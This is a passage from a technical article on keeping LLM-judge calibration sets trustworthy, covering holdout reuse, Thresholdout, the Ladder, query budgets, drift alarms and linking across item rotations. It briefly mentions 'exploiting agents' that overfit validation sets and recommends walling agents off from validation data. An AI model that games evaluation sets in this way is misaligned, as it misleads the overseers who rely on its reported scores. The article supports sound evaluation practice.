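The prompts are equally similar in every row. A team could gain more than 4 points by luck with 200 items, but would hardly notice the effect with 50,000.

A second explanation is that successful methods are simple enough to describe briefly, as the compression experiments suggest. Prompt optimisation provides some support for this. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers from their best prompt and kept only its general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim. On 100 test tasks, the full prompt produced a gain of 0.083 and the rules alone produced a gain of 0.047. The difference of 0.036 could be due to chance.

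*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) compares prompts for detecting hate speech, a task similar to a judge's pass-or-fail decision. An optimiser tested each prompt on up to 160 examples. One version scored prompts only on accuracy, while another also penalised wording to which a language model assigns low probability.

| Prompt | Error on tuning examples | Error on test examples |
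|---|---|---|
| Short, handwritten question | 17.5% | 14.5% |
| Long definition, optimised for accuracy alone | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| "Is this hate speech?", optimised with the penalty | 13.1% | 11.2% |

Optimising for accuracy alone halved the error on the tuning examples but barely changed it on the test set. The short prompt did worse on the tuning examples but better on the test set. These results come from one dataset and one model, so they don't show that short prompts are always safer.

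Short prompts also give a much weaker guarantee on small sets. If a prompt has at most 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the description-length bound limits the gap between measured and true accuracy to about 6 percentage points with 50,000 items. With 200 items, the bound is a useless 98 points. Actual gaps are usually far smaller, but the team has to measure them for a set of that size.

Sets with fewer plausible answers are also easier to overfit. Many judges choose only between pass and fail, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

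The largest difference may be the feedback. Kaggle's public leaderboard gave contestants scores, and scores were all that the research agents in the main experiments saw of the validation set. A team that tunes a judge usually reads each disagreement, along with the expert's reasons, and writes a rule to fix it. Some of those rules may help with only one or two items. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a counting prompt that gains a rule about classifying tomatoes as vegetables. A rule to list every item before counting would help with many more inputs.

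Access to individual items can lead to severe overfitting, as the exploiting agents and Mitra and Mahmud's 95.3% result show, but it does not always do so. Kochelka and colleagues tuned their prompt on labelled texts, yet the four judges they had not used in the tuning agreed with people about as well on new texts as on the old ones.

Many judge sets are also too small for a team to tell whether it has overfitted. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 labelled samples, 20 to supply worked examples for the judge's prompt and 10 to check the result. Average agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten samples are too few to show whether a gain of that size would hold on new samples.

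### Telling overfitting from chance and from a shifted test set

Running the same prompt twice shows how much of a change could come from the judge's inconsistency. When Kochelka and colleagues did this on their 540 tuning texts, DeepSeek changed 11.1% of its scores and Kimi changed 8.9%. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell by 0.024, from 0.592 to 0.568, which is much less than its fall of 0.205 on the held-out texts.

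Estimates of overfitting also depend on which items happened to land in each set, and repeated runs don't measure that variation. Suppose a team has 200 tuning items and 200 held-out items, and switching from the original prompt to the tuned one changes whether the judge is right on 15% of them. The estimate of overfitting then has a standard error of about 3.9 points, even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Overfitting would have to reach about 11 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a team that finds no significant overfitting may still have a few points of it.

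A change in the kind of item between tuning and testing can also look like overfitting. For example, the database-query judge that Liu and colleagues examined agreed with people far less on flagged queries than on random ones. If a team tunes its judge on an ordinary sample and then tests it on difficult cases, the judge will look overfitted even if the tuning worked.

Narrow rules can cause the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues note that an optimised prompt may do well on held-out items from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones. A held-out set from the original pool cannot reveal this failure. To tell these possibilities apart, a team can extend the earlier check on unused archived outputs by running both the original and tuned prompts on those outputs and on a fresh sample of current work.

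| Tuned prompt's gain on unused items from the same pool | Tuned prompt's gain on a fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As large as during tuning | As large as during tuning | The gain is real |
| As large as during tuning | As large as during tuning, but both prompts score lower | The gain is real, and current work is harder to judge |
| Much smaller | Much smaller | The prompt overfitted to the tuning items |
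| As large as during tuning | Much smaller | The prompt's new rules suit the old kind of work better than the new |

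## How to limit what each use of the set reveals

Each time a team revises a prompt after testing it on held-out items, those items become a little more like tuning items. Three published methods slow this down by releasing less information after each test. With only a few hundred items, their guarantees are too weak to certify much, but a small team can follow simple rules based on the same ideas.

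### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, uses two sets. The team can do anything it likes with the first, which for a judge would be the tuning set. Only the software can read the second, the holdout set. When the team asks how often a prompt agrees with people, the software follows these steps:

1. Measure agreement on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, report the figure from the tuning set.
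3. If they differ by more, report the holdout figure with random noise added, and take one unit off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold, so a result close to the threshold reveals little. With a threshold of 4 points, if a prompt scores 84% on the tuning set and 82% on the holdout, the software reports 84%. The team learns only that the holdout roughly confirms the score. A prompt that scores 93% on the tuning set and 83% on the holdout has probably overfitted to the tuning set, so the software reports something like 82% and reduces the budget.

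Because confirmations reveal so little, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, n, as long as the number of overfitted prompts grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 features and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They split 20,000 examples equally between a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the labels in the same direction on both halves, kept the 500 strongest and combined them into one classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both halves. When the analyst could consult the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points, the size of the threshold.

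In a second experiment, 20 of the features carried a weak signal, enough for an ideal classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the method did not hide real patterns along with the false ones.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and according to the paper, the proof's values are not meant to be used directly. They would be impractical for a judge, because the theorem requires about 1.3 million holdout items to answer 50 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one.

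The looser settings from the experiment don't suit small sets either. With 10,000 examples in each half, a 4-point gap is more than five standard errors. With 200 items in each set and 80% agreement, the same gap is only one standard error, so about a third of prompts would cross the threshold without any overfitting. Similar prompts would tend to cross it together because they are scored on the same items, and the budget could run out within a few tests.

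Nakkiran and Błasiok point out another weakness of Thresholdout. Bad ideas use up its budget, and most of a team's ideas may be bad when it explores freely.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where people care mainly about the best score so far. If a new entry beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, the software publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant cannot tell whether the new entry fell just short or failed badly.

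A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so *The Ladder* also gives a version that calculates the step from the data. It compares the two entries item by item and requires a lead of one standard error of the difference. If two judge prompts differ in correctness on 15% of 200 items, one standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the new prompt has to get at least six more items right than the old one.

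This test is lenient, since a prompt no better than the current one would pass about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because entrants repeat it and adapt to the results. It still works well against the random-guesser attack described earlier. Each update raises the score that the next entry must beat, which makes another lucky update less likely, so the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. In a test with 4,000 labels, the attack gained no more than the best of that many guessers would gain by luck.

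The Ladder also does little harm when nobody is cheating. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, and the differences from Kaggle's own rankings were not statistically significant. They also suggest that the Ladder helps explain why overfitting is often mild in practice, because people who use a holdout only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the last one already follow roughly the same procedure.

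### One-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues removed the score from the Ladder. Their version returns only "improved" or "not improved" after each test. Before starting, the researchers set a maximum number of tests and of improvements, and the software stops when it reaches either limit.

They compared AI research agents that received only these one-bit answers with agents that saw full validation scores, and ran each kind three times on eight datasets. On all eight, the one-bit agents did as well as the others or slightly better on hidden test data. The researchers suggest that an agent mostly chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without a precise score.

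This result may not carry over to a judge's calibration set. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents had large training sets. On a small set, the answer "improved" is often luck, because this version accepts a lead of a single item. A team that tested 50 equally good prompts on 200 items would get the answer "improved" about four times, including once for the first prompt, which always gets that answer. Requiring a minimum lead, as the Ladder does, would remove many of these false improvements without weakening the guarantee.

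### What the guarantee is worth on 200 items

The guarantee uses the description-length margin given earlier, which depends on the number of possible histories. Suppose the limits are 50 tests and 7 improvements. The first prompt always counts as an improvement, so the history up to the seventh depends only on where the other six fell among the remaining 49 tests. There are about 14 million possibilities. The margin is:

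margin = √(ln(2N / δ′) / (2n))

Here *N* is the number of possible histories, *n* is the number of items, and δ′ is the error probability allowed for each improvement, in this case 0.05 / 7. With 95% probability, every prompt that counted as an improvement has a measured agreement within its margin of the true agreement.

| Improvement | Possible histories | 200 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
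|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ±11.9 points | ±5.3 | ±2.4 |
| Second | 49 | ±15.4 | ±6.9 | ±3.1 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | ±19.7 | ±8.8 | ±3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | ±23.5 | ±10.5 | ±4.7 |

With 5,000 items, the guarantee can confirm real progress. On the study's five classification tasks, a tighter formula for right-or-wrong results gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and test accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

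With 200 items, it can't confirm the improvements most judge teams care about. Even under the tighter formula, if a seventh improvement brings a judge's measured accuracy to 90%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 98.5%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 4,400 items.

These are again worst-case margins. The earlier example of 50 similar prompts on 200 items produced only about 4 points of inflation. For a single test on 200 items, the formula gives ±9.6 points, while the usual 95% interval at 80% agreement is about ±5.5.

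A small team can still use the formula to compare policies. The formula's margin grows with the number of improvements but shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so it is usually easier to test rarely than to label enough items to test often.

The guarantee holds only if the team fixes the limits before the first test, because choosing them afterwards to make the margin look good invalidates the calculation. The answers also have to be the only way information about the set reaches the prompt, so the guarantee no longer applies if the model that writes the prompts saw the items in training.

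Another approach is to let tuning inflate the score and then correct it statistically. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested one such method, SIREN, on maths and law questions with 11 models and two ways of tuning prompts. SIREN's average error stayed within 0.21 points at every tuning budget, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so a single corrected score can be further off. Such a correction could give a small team a more realistic estimate than the worst-case margins, but it does not make the items fresh again.

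### Rules for a small set

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a working system, based on the theory, for testing new versions of a model. One group supplies the test set and chooses the required reliability, and another develops the models. The system returns only pass or fail and counts each use of the set. When the set reaches its limit, the system prompts for a new one, and the developers receive the old one to learn from.

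The number of labels needed depends on who sees the results. To estimate accuracy to within 10 points over 32 tests with 99% reliability, the system requires 1,340 labels if developers see every pass or fail, and 404 if the results go to someone else. 404 labels are also enough if developers see the results but the set is retired after the first passing result. If an expert needs five minutes per label, 1,340 labels take about 112 hours and 404 take about 34.

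Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, assuming two seconds per label. Expert labels for a judge take far longer, so a team with a few hundred of them has to accept weaker guarantees. It can keep the same separation:

| Set | What the people tuning the judge see | When the team scores it | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | Items, labels and every error | At any time | The items go stale |
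| Anchor items | Whether there was an alarm | On a fixed schedule | A set number of alarms that led to retuning |
| Sealed set | Pass or fail | Once per release | The budget runs out, or someone inspects its errors |

The team should assign items to these sets at random before anyone starts tuning. With 400 labelled items, it might put 100 in the tuning set, 100 in the anchors and 200 in the sealed set. Near-duplicates, such as several answers to one question, belong in the same set. Otherwise a rule written for one during tuning will also raise the score on those in the other sets.

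The team should write down a pass mark before each sealed test. Suppose one of the two prompts, old or new, is right and the other wrong on 15% of the 200 items, and the new prompt passes if it gets at least 10 more items right than the old one. A new prompt with no real effect on accuracy would pass about 4% of the time. One that is really 8 percentage points better would pass about 89% of the time, but one that is 6 points better would pass only about 68% of the time. Small improvements will usually fail, so it makes sense to collect several on the tuning set and test them together at the next release.

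A query budget limits how many of these tests the team can run. A team with four releases a year might allow five tests, keeping one in reserve for an emergency. If all five changes were useless, the chance that any of them passed would be at most about 20%. Without a budget, the team could keep submitting slightly different prompts until one passed.

The budget works only if the team records every use. Each log entry should give the date, the person, the exact model, prompt and settings, what the test revealed, and what the team decided in response. The log should also include failed runs that still displayed a score, accidental views of an item, and remarks about results on the sealed set, such as a colleague mentioning in a meeting that the judge "still struggles with refund questions."

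Software should enforce the limits where it can, especially if an AI agent does the tuning. Bertran and colleagues did this instead of relying on instructions alone. They kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and let the agents submit models only through a program that returned the permitted answer.

If anyone inspects the judge's errors on sealed items, those items should move to the tuning set. But retiring only the errors inflates the judge's score on the items that remain. Suppose the judge is right on 160 of 200 items, and the team inspects and retires 20 of its mistakes. The judge is now right on 160 of the remaining 180, so its score rises from 80% to 89% without any change to the judge. To avoid this, the team can draw a random block of items, inspect both the right and wrong verdicts, and retire the whole block. A block of 40 would contain about eight errors,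 and the expected score on the rest would stay at 80%.

The team can also reduce labelling by comparing two versions of the judge only on the items where they disagree, because, as Renggli and colleagues point out, the other items cannot affect the difference in accuracy. For example, a team could run two judge prompts on 1,000 new outputs and ask people to label the 100 or so on which the verdicts differ. The standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, compared with about 3 points if people labelled 100 randomly chosen outputs. The graders shouldn't know which prompt gave which verdict. The comparison measures only the difference in accuracy, so the team still needs to label a random sample to find out how accurate either prompt is.

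### The cost of hiding errors

A team can't learn what to fix from a pass-or-fail result. The errors are usually the most useful thing a team learns from a test, and in the study by Lumer and colleagues, detailed comments produced better prompts than a single score. Keeping the errors strictly secret could leave a team with a reliable way to measure its judge but no improvement in the judge itself.

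The usual reply is that the team can study errors on the tuning set. Thresholdout places no restrictions on the training data, and Nakkiran and Błasiok let scientists explore one part of their data however they like, while queries to the other part return only "true" or "false". The one-bit agents support this reply, since they did no worse without scores when they had plenty of training data.

The reply is weaker when labels are scarce, because the team can't learn from sealed items. Suppose one kind of failure affects 2% of outputs. A tuning set of 100 items has an 87% chance of containing at least one example but will contain only two on average, which may be too few to show a pattern. If all 400 items were available for tuning, there would be about eight. A team in this position can look for more examples in live work, using people's complaints and the judge's own borderline scores to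 decide what to label. Items chosen this way would be a biased sample for measurement, but they are fine for tuning.

While a judge still makes obvious mistakes, it may be better to put nearly all the labels in the tuning set. Large errors are easy to see, and measuring a poor judge precisely has little value. A sealed set becomes worthwhile once the remaining improvements are small enough to confuse with luck, or once people start relying on the judge's scores.

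A failed test can still leave the team stuck, particularly if the team suspects that the sealed labels are wrong. The independent audit described earlier can correct the labels without revealing the details to the team. If label errors don't explain the failure, the team can open the whole sealed set to learn from it, then build a new one. Replacing the set is expensive, but it is better than looking at a few errors and continuing to treat the set as sealed.

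Renggli and colleagues give an example of a useful hidden test. They replayed eight successive versions of a system that classified emotions in messages, using 5,509 test items. The last version did best on the developers' own data, but the seventh did better than the last on the test data, and all three pass rules they tried kept the seventh.

### Why drift alarms also need a budget

Anchor items lose their independence if the team retunes the judge after each alarm. The alarm itself reveals little about the items, so most of the damage comes from using them to choose the fix.

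Suppose agreement on 100 anchors falls after a model update, and the team tries 10 equally good prompts to restore it. With the standard error of 4 points and the correlation of 0.75 used earlier, the best of the 10 will look about 3 points better than it is. If true agreement has fallen by 5 points and none of the prompts helps, the anchors will show a loss of only about 2 points. The team may conclude that it has fixed most of the problem, and its new baseline will be too high.

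Even a team that never looks at the anchor scores learns something from when alarms occur. Weekly checks for a year can produce 53 alarm histories if there is at most one alarm, and about 23,500 if there are up to three. If the team retunes in response to alarms, the worst-case margin on 200 anchors is about 14 points in the first case and 19 in the second. As with the one-bit method, long stretches without an alarm add little to the margin, and each extra alarm adds more.

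False alarms make this worse, because each one could lead the team to change a judge that was working normally. After each retuning, the monitor restarts with a new baseline and a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 10% per run, five independent runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Some drift checks, such as Sunkavalli's, compare the judge's new scores only with its old ones. These checks don't use the human labels, so they cannot reveal them. But if the team retunes the judge until the old scores return, it fits the new judge to the old one's verdicts on those particular items, including its mistakes.

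When an alarm goes off, the team should therefore investigate, but it should not use the anchors to fix the judge. It can first score the anchors again to rule out a temporary fault. If the change is real and the provider still offers the previous model, the team can go back to it and avoid retuning. Otherwise, the team can look for the cause in the tuning set and newly labelled outputs, use that data to revise the prompt, and check the result with one of its planned sealed tests. It then scores the anchors to set a new baseline, but doesn't use that score to choose between prompts.

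The log should record each alarm that leads to a new prompt. The team should decide in advance how many of these to allow, perhaps three, before replacing the anchors.

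## How to replace items without losing the record over time

A team that never replaces its calibration items can compare the judge's results on any two dates, but the set gradually goes stale. If the team replaces every item, the set is up to date, but a change in agreement could come from either the judge or the new items. Organisations that run school tests have the same problem, because they need new questions for each round and this year's scores have to mean the same as last year's. They reuse some questions and use the results on those to work out how the new test compares with the old one, a method they call linking.

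A team with 240 labelled items has three main options.

| Method | New labels per quarter | Items left from a year ago | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole set each quarter | 240 | None | Mixes up changes in the judge with changes in the items |
| Rotate 60 items each quarter, oldest first | 60 | None | Errors build up over a series of comparisons |
| Keep a fixed core of 60 and rotate 60 of the other 180 | 60 | 60 | The core goes stale and may leak |

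Full replacement works if the team only wants to know how well the judge does on current work. If the agreement rate is 80%, the difference in that rate between two random sets of 240 items has a standard error of 3.7 points, however far apart in time the sets are. But full replacement takes four times as many labels as rotation.

Rotation takes less effort, but the set lags behind current traffic. If a new kind of request suddenly grows to 40% of traffic, it makes up only 10% of the set after the first refresh and reaches 40% after the fourth. The team should therefore also report agreement on the newest 60 items alone. That figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

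Large testing programmes rotate their questions too. TIMSS and PIRLS, which are international tests of mathematics, science and reading, keep 60% of their questions from one round to the next, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*. The TIMSS eighth-grade mathematics tests of 2007 and 2011 shared 126 questions.

### How linking works

Suppose a provider updates a judge in the same quarter that the team replaces 60 of the 240 calibration items. The table shows how many of the judge's verdicts match the human labels.

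| Items | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 180 common items | 144 (80%) | 153 (85%) |
| 60 retired items | 48 (80%) | – |
| 60 new items | – | 39 (65%) |
| Whole set | 192 (80%) | 192 (80%) |

Agreement on the whole set is 80% in both quarters, but the judge improved by 5 points on the items used in both. The new items are harder, so the overall figure doesn't show the improvement. To express the second quarter's result on the first quarter's scale, the team adds 5 points to the first quarter's 80% and records 85%. Testing specialists call this mean linking. In the third quarter, the team starts from 85% and adds the change on the items shared by the second and third quarters. Statisticians chain a price index in a similar way when the basket of goods changes.

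The calculation assumes that the judge would have improved by the same amount on the retired items. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a reference chapter on school and admissions tests, recommends choosing common items that represent the whole test and have a similar average difficulty. A long-standing rule is to have at least 20 common items, or 20% of the test.

That minimum is too low for a judge. Thousands of people may take a school test, so their individual luck averages out, but a team usually has just one judge to compare with its predecessor. If correctness changes on 10% of items, a link based on 20 common items has a standard error of 7 points.

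But a judge, unlike most students, can take both the old test and the new one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models don't get tired or improve with practice, so every model can answer every item. If the judge grades the 60 outgoing items one last time, all 240 old items become common, and there is no need to assume anything about the retired ones.

### A quarterly schedule

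A team with 240 items could replace the oldest 60 each quarter, so that consecutive sets share 180. At the start, it would randomly divide the items into four batches so that the first ones replaced are not all of one kind. It would also label another 60 items as a sealed core and score them only once a year.

If correctness changes on 10% of the common items, each quarterly link has a standard error of √(0.10 / 180), or about 2.4 points. The variances of independent links add, so the standard error over four links is √4 times as large, or about 4.7 points. The core needs only one comparison for the whole year. If correctness changes on 10% of its items in that year, the standard error is √(0.10 / 60), or about 4.1 points.

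| Comparison | Standard error | Change the team has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| One quarterly link, 180 common items | 2.4 points | 7 points |
| Four quarterly links, 180 common items | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| Four quarterly links, with outgoing items scored again | 4.1 points | 11 points |
| Sealed core of 60, first date against last | 4.1 points | 11 points |

None of these comparisons can reliably detect a 5-point change over a year. A fixed core would need about 310 items to do that.

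The core's advantage over the chain of 180-item links also depends on how much the judge changes. If the provider replaces the model several times and correctness changes on 20% of the core over the year, the core's standard error rises to 5.8 points. The core is more precise than the chain only if that share stays below about 13%. The chain does better if the judge is stable for most of the year, because a quarter in which no verdict changes adds no error. Consecutive links also share many items, so some of their errors may cancel.

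A better reason to keep the core is that it can reveal bias in the chain. If leakage inflates each link by 1 point, the linked record is 4 points too high after a year. The core avoids most of this inflation because the judge sees it so rarely. But the difference between the core and linked estimates has a standard error of about 6 points, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

Testing programmes have long dealt with errors that build up this way. Moses describes a study that found the scale of the SAT, the American college admissions test, had drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's developers linked each new version to four old ones so no single faulty link could distort the record. The OECD includes linking error when it tests whether a trend in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, is statistically significant.

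A team can add links by archiving some of its retired items. If it keeps half of the original 240 items unseen and has the judge score them again a year later, the direct comparison has a standard error of 2.9 points, assuming that whether the judge is correct has changed on 10% of them. But the team cannot use the archived items for tuning.

### Common items that have changed

A common item is useful for linking only if its difficulty stays the same. An item gets easier if its label leaks, and it can seem harder if its label becomes outdated, because a newer judge that gives the current answer is marked wrong. Testing organisations look for questions on which a group of test takers does unexpectedly well or badly given its results on the rest of the test, and they may drop those questions from the link.

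With one judge, a single changed verdict is weak evidence about an item, so the team has to compare groups of items. For example, it can check whether the judge improved more on the oldest 60 common items than on the other 120. If correctness changes on 10% of the items, the difference in improvement has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The team will therefore probably notice only a large leak in any one quarter, although it can combine results from several quarters.

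Removing items can bias the comparison between an old judge and a new one. Suppose the new judge corrects nine of the old judge's errors on 180 common items but makes nine new ones, so its overall agreement with the labels is the same. The team reviews only the nine new errors and removes five items whose labels are outdated. On the remaining 175 items, the new judge has nine gains and four losses, so agreement appears to improve by 2.9 percentage points. To avoid this, the team should set the rule for removal beforehand, and a grader should review all 18 changed items without knowing which judge gave which verdict.

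### Limits on exposure

Testing organisations limit how often they use each question because people remember questions and pass them on. They also have to replace questions they have made public. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the organisers rebuilt some groups of questions from 2018 after releasing part of their content, changing the groups as little as possible.

Replacing the oldest items first limits how many times each item in a calibration set is used. In the quarterly schedule, the team scores each new item four times, plus once more if it rescores outgoing items. Retiring items at random would leave about 76 of the original 240 after a year, enough for a direct comparison with a standard error of 3.6 points. But about eight would remain after three years, and there would be no limit on how often any one item could be used.

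Continuous monitoring uses items much faster. In Li's largest configuration, the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth output. At that rate, a judge scoring 10,000 outputs a day would re-score each anchor about ten times a day. The team should therefore keep separate items for its yearly comparisons.

If someone has inspected an item or pasted it into a prompt, the team should replace it early, at the next refresh, and log the reason.

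### Converting scores from a new judge

Linking can also put two judges' scores on the same scale, for example when a provider replaces a model that grades from 0 to 10. Both judges score the same items, and the team looks for a formula that converts the new scores to the old scale.

Mean linking adds the difference between the two averages. Linear linking also matches the spread:

converted score = old average + (old SD / new SD) × (new score − new average)

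Suppose the old judge's scores on the common items average 6.0 with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5, and the new judge's average 5.2 with an SD of 1.0. A score of 6.2 from the new judge is one SD above its average, so it converts to 7.5, one SD above the old judge's average. Mean linking would convert it to 7.0.

Equipercentile linking instead matches ranks, so the new judge's 70th-percentile score becomes the old judge's 70th-percentile score. It can fit a curved relationship between the two judges' scores, but it needs more data. Sunkavalli tested all three methods by using 100 human-scored essays to convert 12 judges' scores to the human scale. The table gives the root-mean-square error on other essays, out of 1,000 points.

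| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| No conversion | 191 |
| Mean | 160 |
| Linear | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 178 |

The difference between mean and linear linking could be due to chance. Equipercentile linking did worse because it fitted irregularities in the 100 essays. Mean linking achieved most of the gain with a small sample, cutting the error to 167 with 10 essays and 162 with 30.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) proposed a fixed set of 32 conversations that anyone could use to put a new judge on a common scale. The conversations come from recordings of strangers talking, and the human scores come from the speakers' own survey answers. Matching the average and SD on 32 random conversations reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one from 0.70 to 0.51. Choosing the 32 carefully reduced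 it to 0.48. Matching only the highest and lowest scores increased the distance to 1.11, because those depend on a few unusual conversations.

Judges on the same scale can still be wrong about individual items. Züfle and colleagues applied their conversion to a separate set of customer-service calls, where it reduced the average distance between the judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But a rule that always chose the shorter of two calls picked the more successful one 65% of the time, and most of the judges did no better. People agreed with one another 84% of the time.

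Moses's guideline for predicting individual results from converted scores is a correlation of at least 0.875 between the two sets of scores. A linear conversion needs a correlation that high to halve the uncertainty about an individual score. The judges in Sunkavalli's study had correlations with human scores of only 0.47 to 0.56, so the conversion is better suited to averages. No conversion can fix a judge that puts items in a different order or gives nearly all of them the same score.

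When a team has few common items, applying only part of the measured adjustment in case the rest is noise is a poor choice if the new items may be much harder than the old ones. Researchers tested this compromise on groups of 19 to 70 people taking a licensing exam. It did worse than other linear methods because the versions of the exam differed markedly in difficulty, according to an abstract in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

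The judge's old error rates may not apply to a new system, even after a successful link. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that reusing one set of error rates for different AI systems can distort estimates of their accuracy, and comparisons between them even more. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both an old and a new system, but its specificity falls from 0.80 on the old system to 0.70 on the new one. If the new system's true pass rate is 80%, correcting the judge's pass rate with the old specificity gives an estimate of 83%.

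### Estimating the difficulty of each item

Item response theory offers a more ambitious way to link sets, by estimating the difficulty of every item. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) uses to test language models with fewer questions. For a judge, the model would be:

probability of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

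Here *a* is the judge's ability and *d* is the item's difficulty. A judge is right half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is 1 higher. Once the team knows the difficulties, it can compare judges that have graded different items.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to add new tests to a collection without rerunning old models. They estimated the difficulty and related properties of items in the first test, selected representative items as anchors and fixed their values permanently. When they added a new test, they estimated values for its items and left the old values unchanged, so earlier results stayed on the same scale.

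In experiments with more than 400 models, 100 anchor items per test were enough to predict a model's full score to within 2 or 3 percentage points on average. The error stayed low as the collection of tests grew. Choosing anchors that covered the full range of difficulty worked much better than choosing the items that best separated strong models from weak ones.

The method needs results from many models. On one collection of six tests, predictions were unreliable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100. Few teams have that many judges to compare. A team could run dozens of open-weight models on its calibration set without more human labels. However, Habba and colleagues tested the method on models answering questions with known answers, not on judges compared with human labels. The benefit also shrinks as the number of anchors grows. With 200 anchors per test, random samples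 ranked the models almost as accurately. For a team with 240 items and a few judges, the simpler links are probably enough.

### Using each sample once

A team that can get a steady supply of labels can test the judge on each sample once and then use the sample for tuning, as Netflix did in the system Kong and colleagues described in August 2026.

Each week, Netflix sampled about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions of those the judge had approved at once, approved after revision and rejected. The samples included extra explanations for newer titles, where problems were most likely to appear first. At least three raters labeled each explanation, and the majority label became the reference.

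The threshold for an alert depends on how much people disagree. The system compares each rater with the majority label, using the same measures as for the judge, such as the share of bad explanations it catches. The judge passes if:

judge's result ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' SD

If three raters score 88%, 92% and 96%, their average is 92% and their SD is 4 points, so the judge must score at least 84%, two SDs below the average. If a harder sample produces scores of 82%, 90% and 98%, the judge needs only 74%. This avoids blaming the judge for items that people also find difficult. But vague guidelines also lower the threshold, because they make raters disagree. The raters also have an advantage over the judge, because each rater's vote helps decide the majority label. With only three raters, the SD is also a very rough estimate.

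The system runs the test on the whole sample and again on new titles alone, because good results on established titles could hide a problem with new ones. If the judge fails on any measure, the system retunes the judge's rubric. A person has to approve the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. When the team adds the labelled explanations to the tuning pool, it leaves some out to keep good and bad examples balanced.

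The judge passed every weekly test during a five-week experiment with tens of millions of Netflix members, so the system never retuned it. Netflix has used the monitoring live but has tested the automatic retuning only offline. Five weeks is also too short to show how well the system would handle changes over a year.

Using each item only once requires 900 new labels a week (three for each of 300 items), which would take 15 hours even at one minute per label. It also makes comparisons between weeks less precise than reusing items would. If the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, the difference in agreement rates between two weekly random samples of 300 has a standard error of 2.4 points. To detect smaller changes in the judge, the team can keep a small set of fixed anchor items alongside the weekly samples.

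### Synthetic replacement items

Random samples contain few examples of rare failures, so teams may write new items or have a language model generate them. Netflix's original set combined real explanations with examples written by experts and borderline examples written by a language model, all labelled by human raters. About 54% of the items were failures, far more than in ordinary output, so the judge's agreement with the raters on this set did not measure its typical performance.

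*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near the limit of what a model can do. It places them on a difficulty scale defined by a fixed anchor set and a panel of reference models. Generating items helps when a new model is so much stronger or weaker than the panel that few existing items are near its limit.

Choosing items because one judge gets them wrong makes comparisons with that judge unfair. Suppose a team has a set of 220 items and adds 20 generated ones that the current judge gets wrong. Another judge of equal ability, with different weaknesses, might get half of the new items right. It would score about 4 percentage points higher on all 240 items, even if the two judges did equally well on the original 220.

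A team also can't rely on AI models to estimate how difficult people will find an item. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared AI-generated and human answers to the same questionnaire. The gap between the easiest and hardest items was about twice as large in the AI data. The order of difficulty was more similar, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.68 on the two parts of the questionnaire.

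Synthetic items can also exaggerate a change in the judge, as Zhang and Yang's constructed anchors did for Gemma. A team should therefore leave synthetic items out of its links and report results on them separately. People still need to label these items, because the model that generated an item may be wrong about whether it is good or bad. It also helps to generate the items with a model unrelated to the judge and to check that none of them copy old calibration items.

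### The order of work at a refresh

The team can reduce bias by doing the work in a fixed order:

1. **Draw.** Select 60 new outputs at random from current use before looking at the judge's verdicts on them. Replace any near-duplicates of existing items with further random draws.
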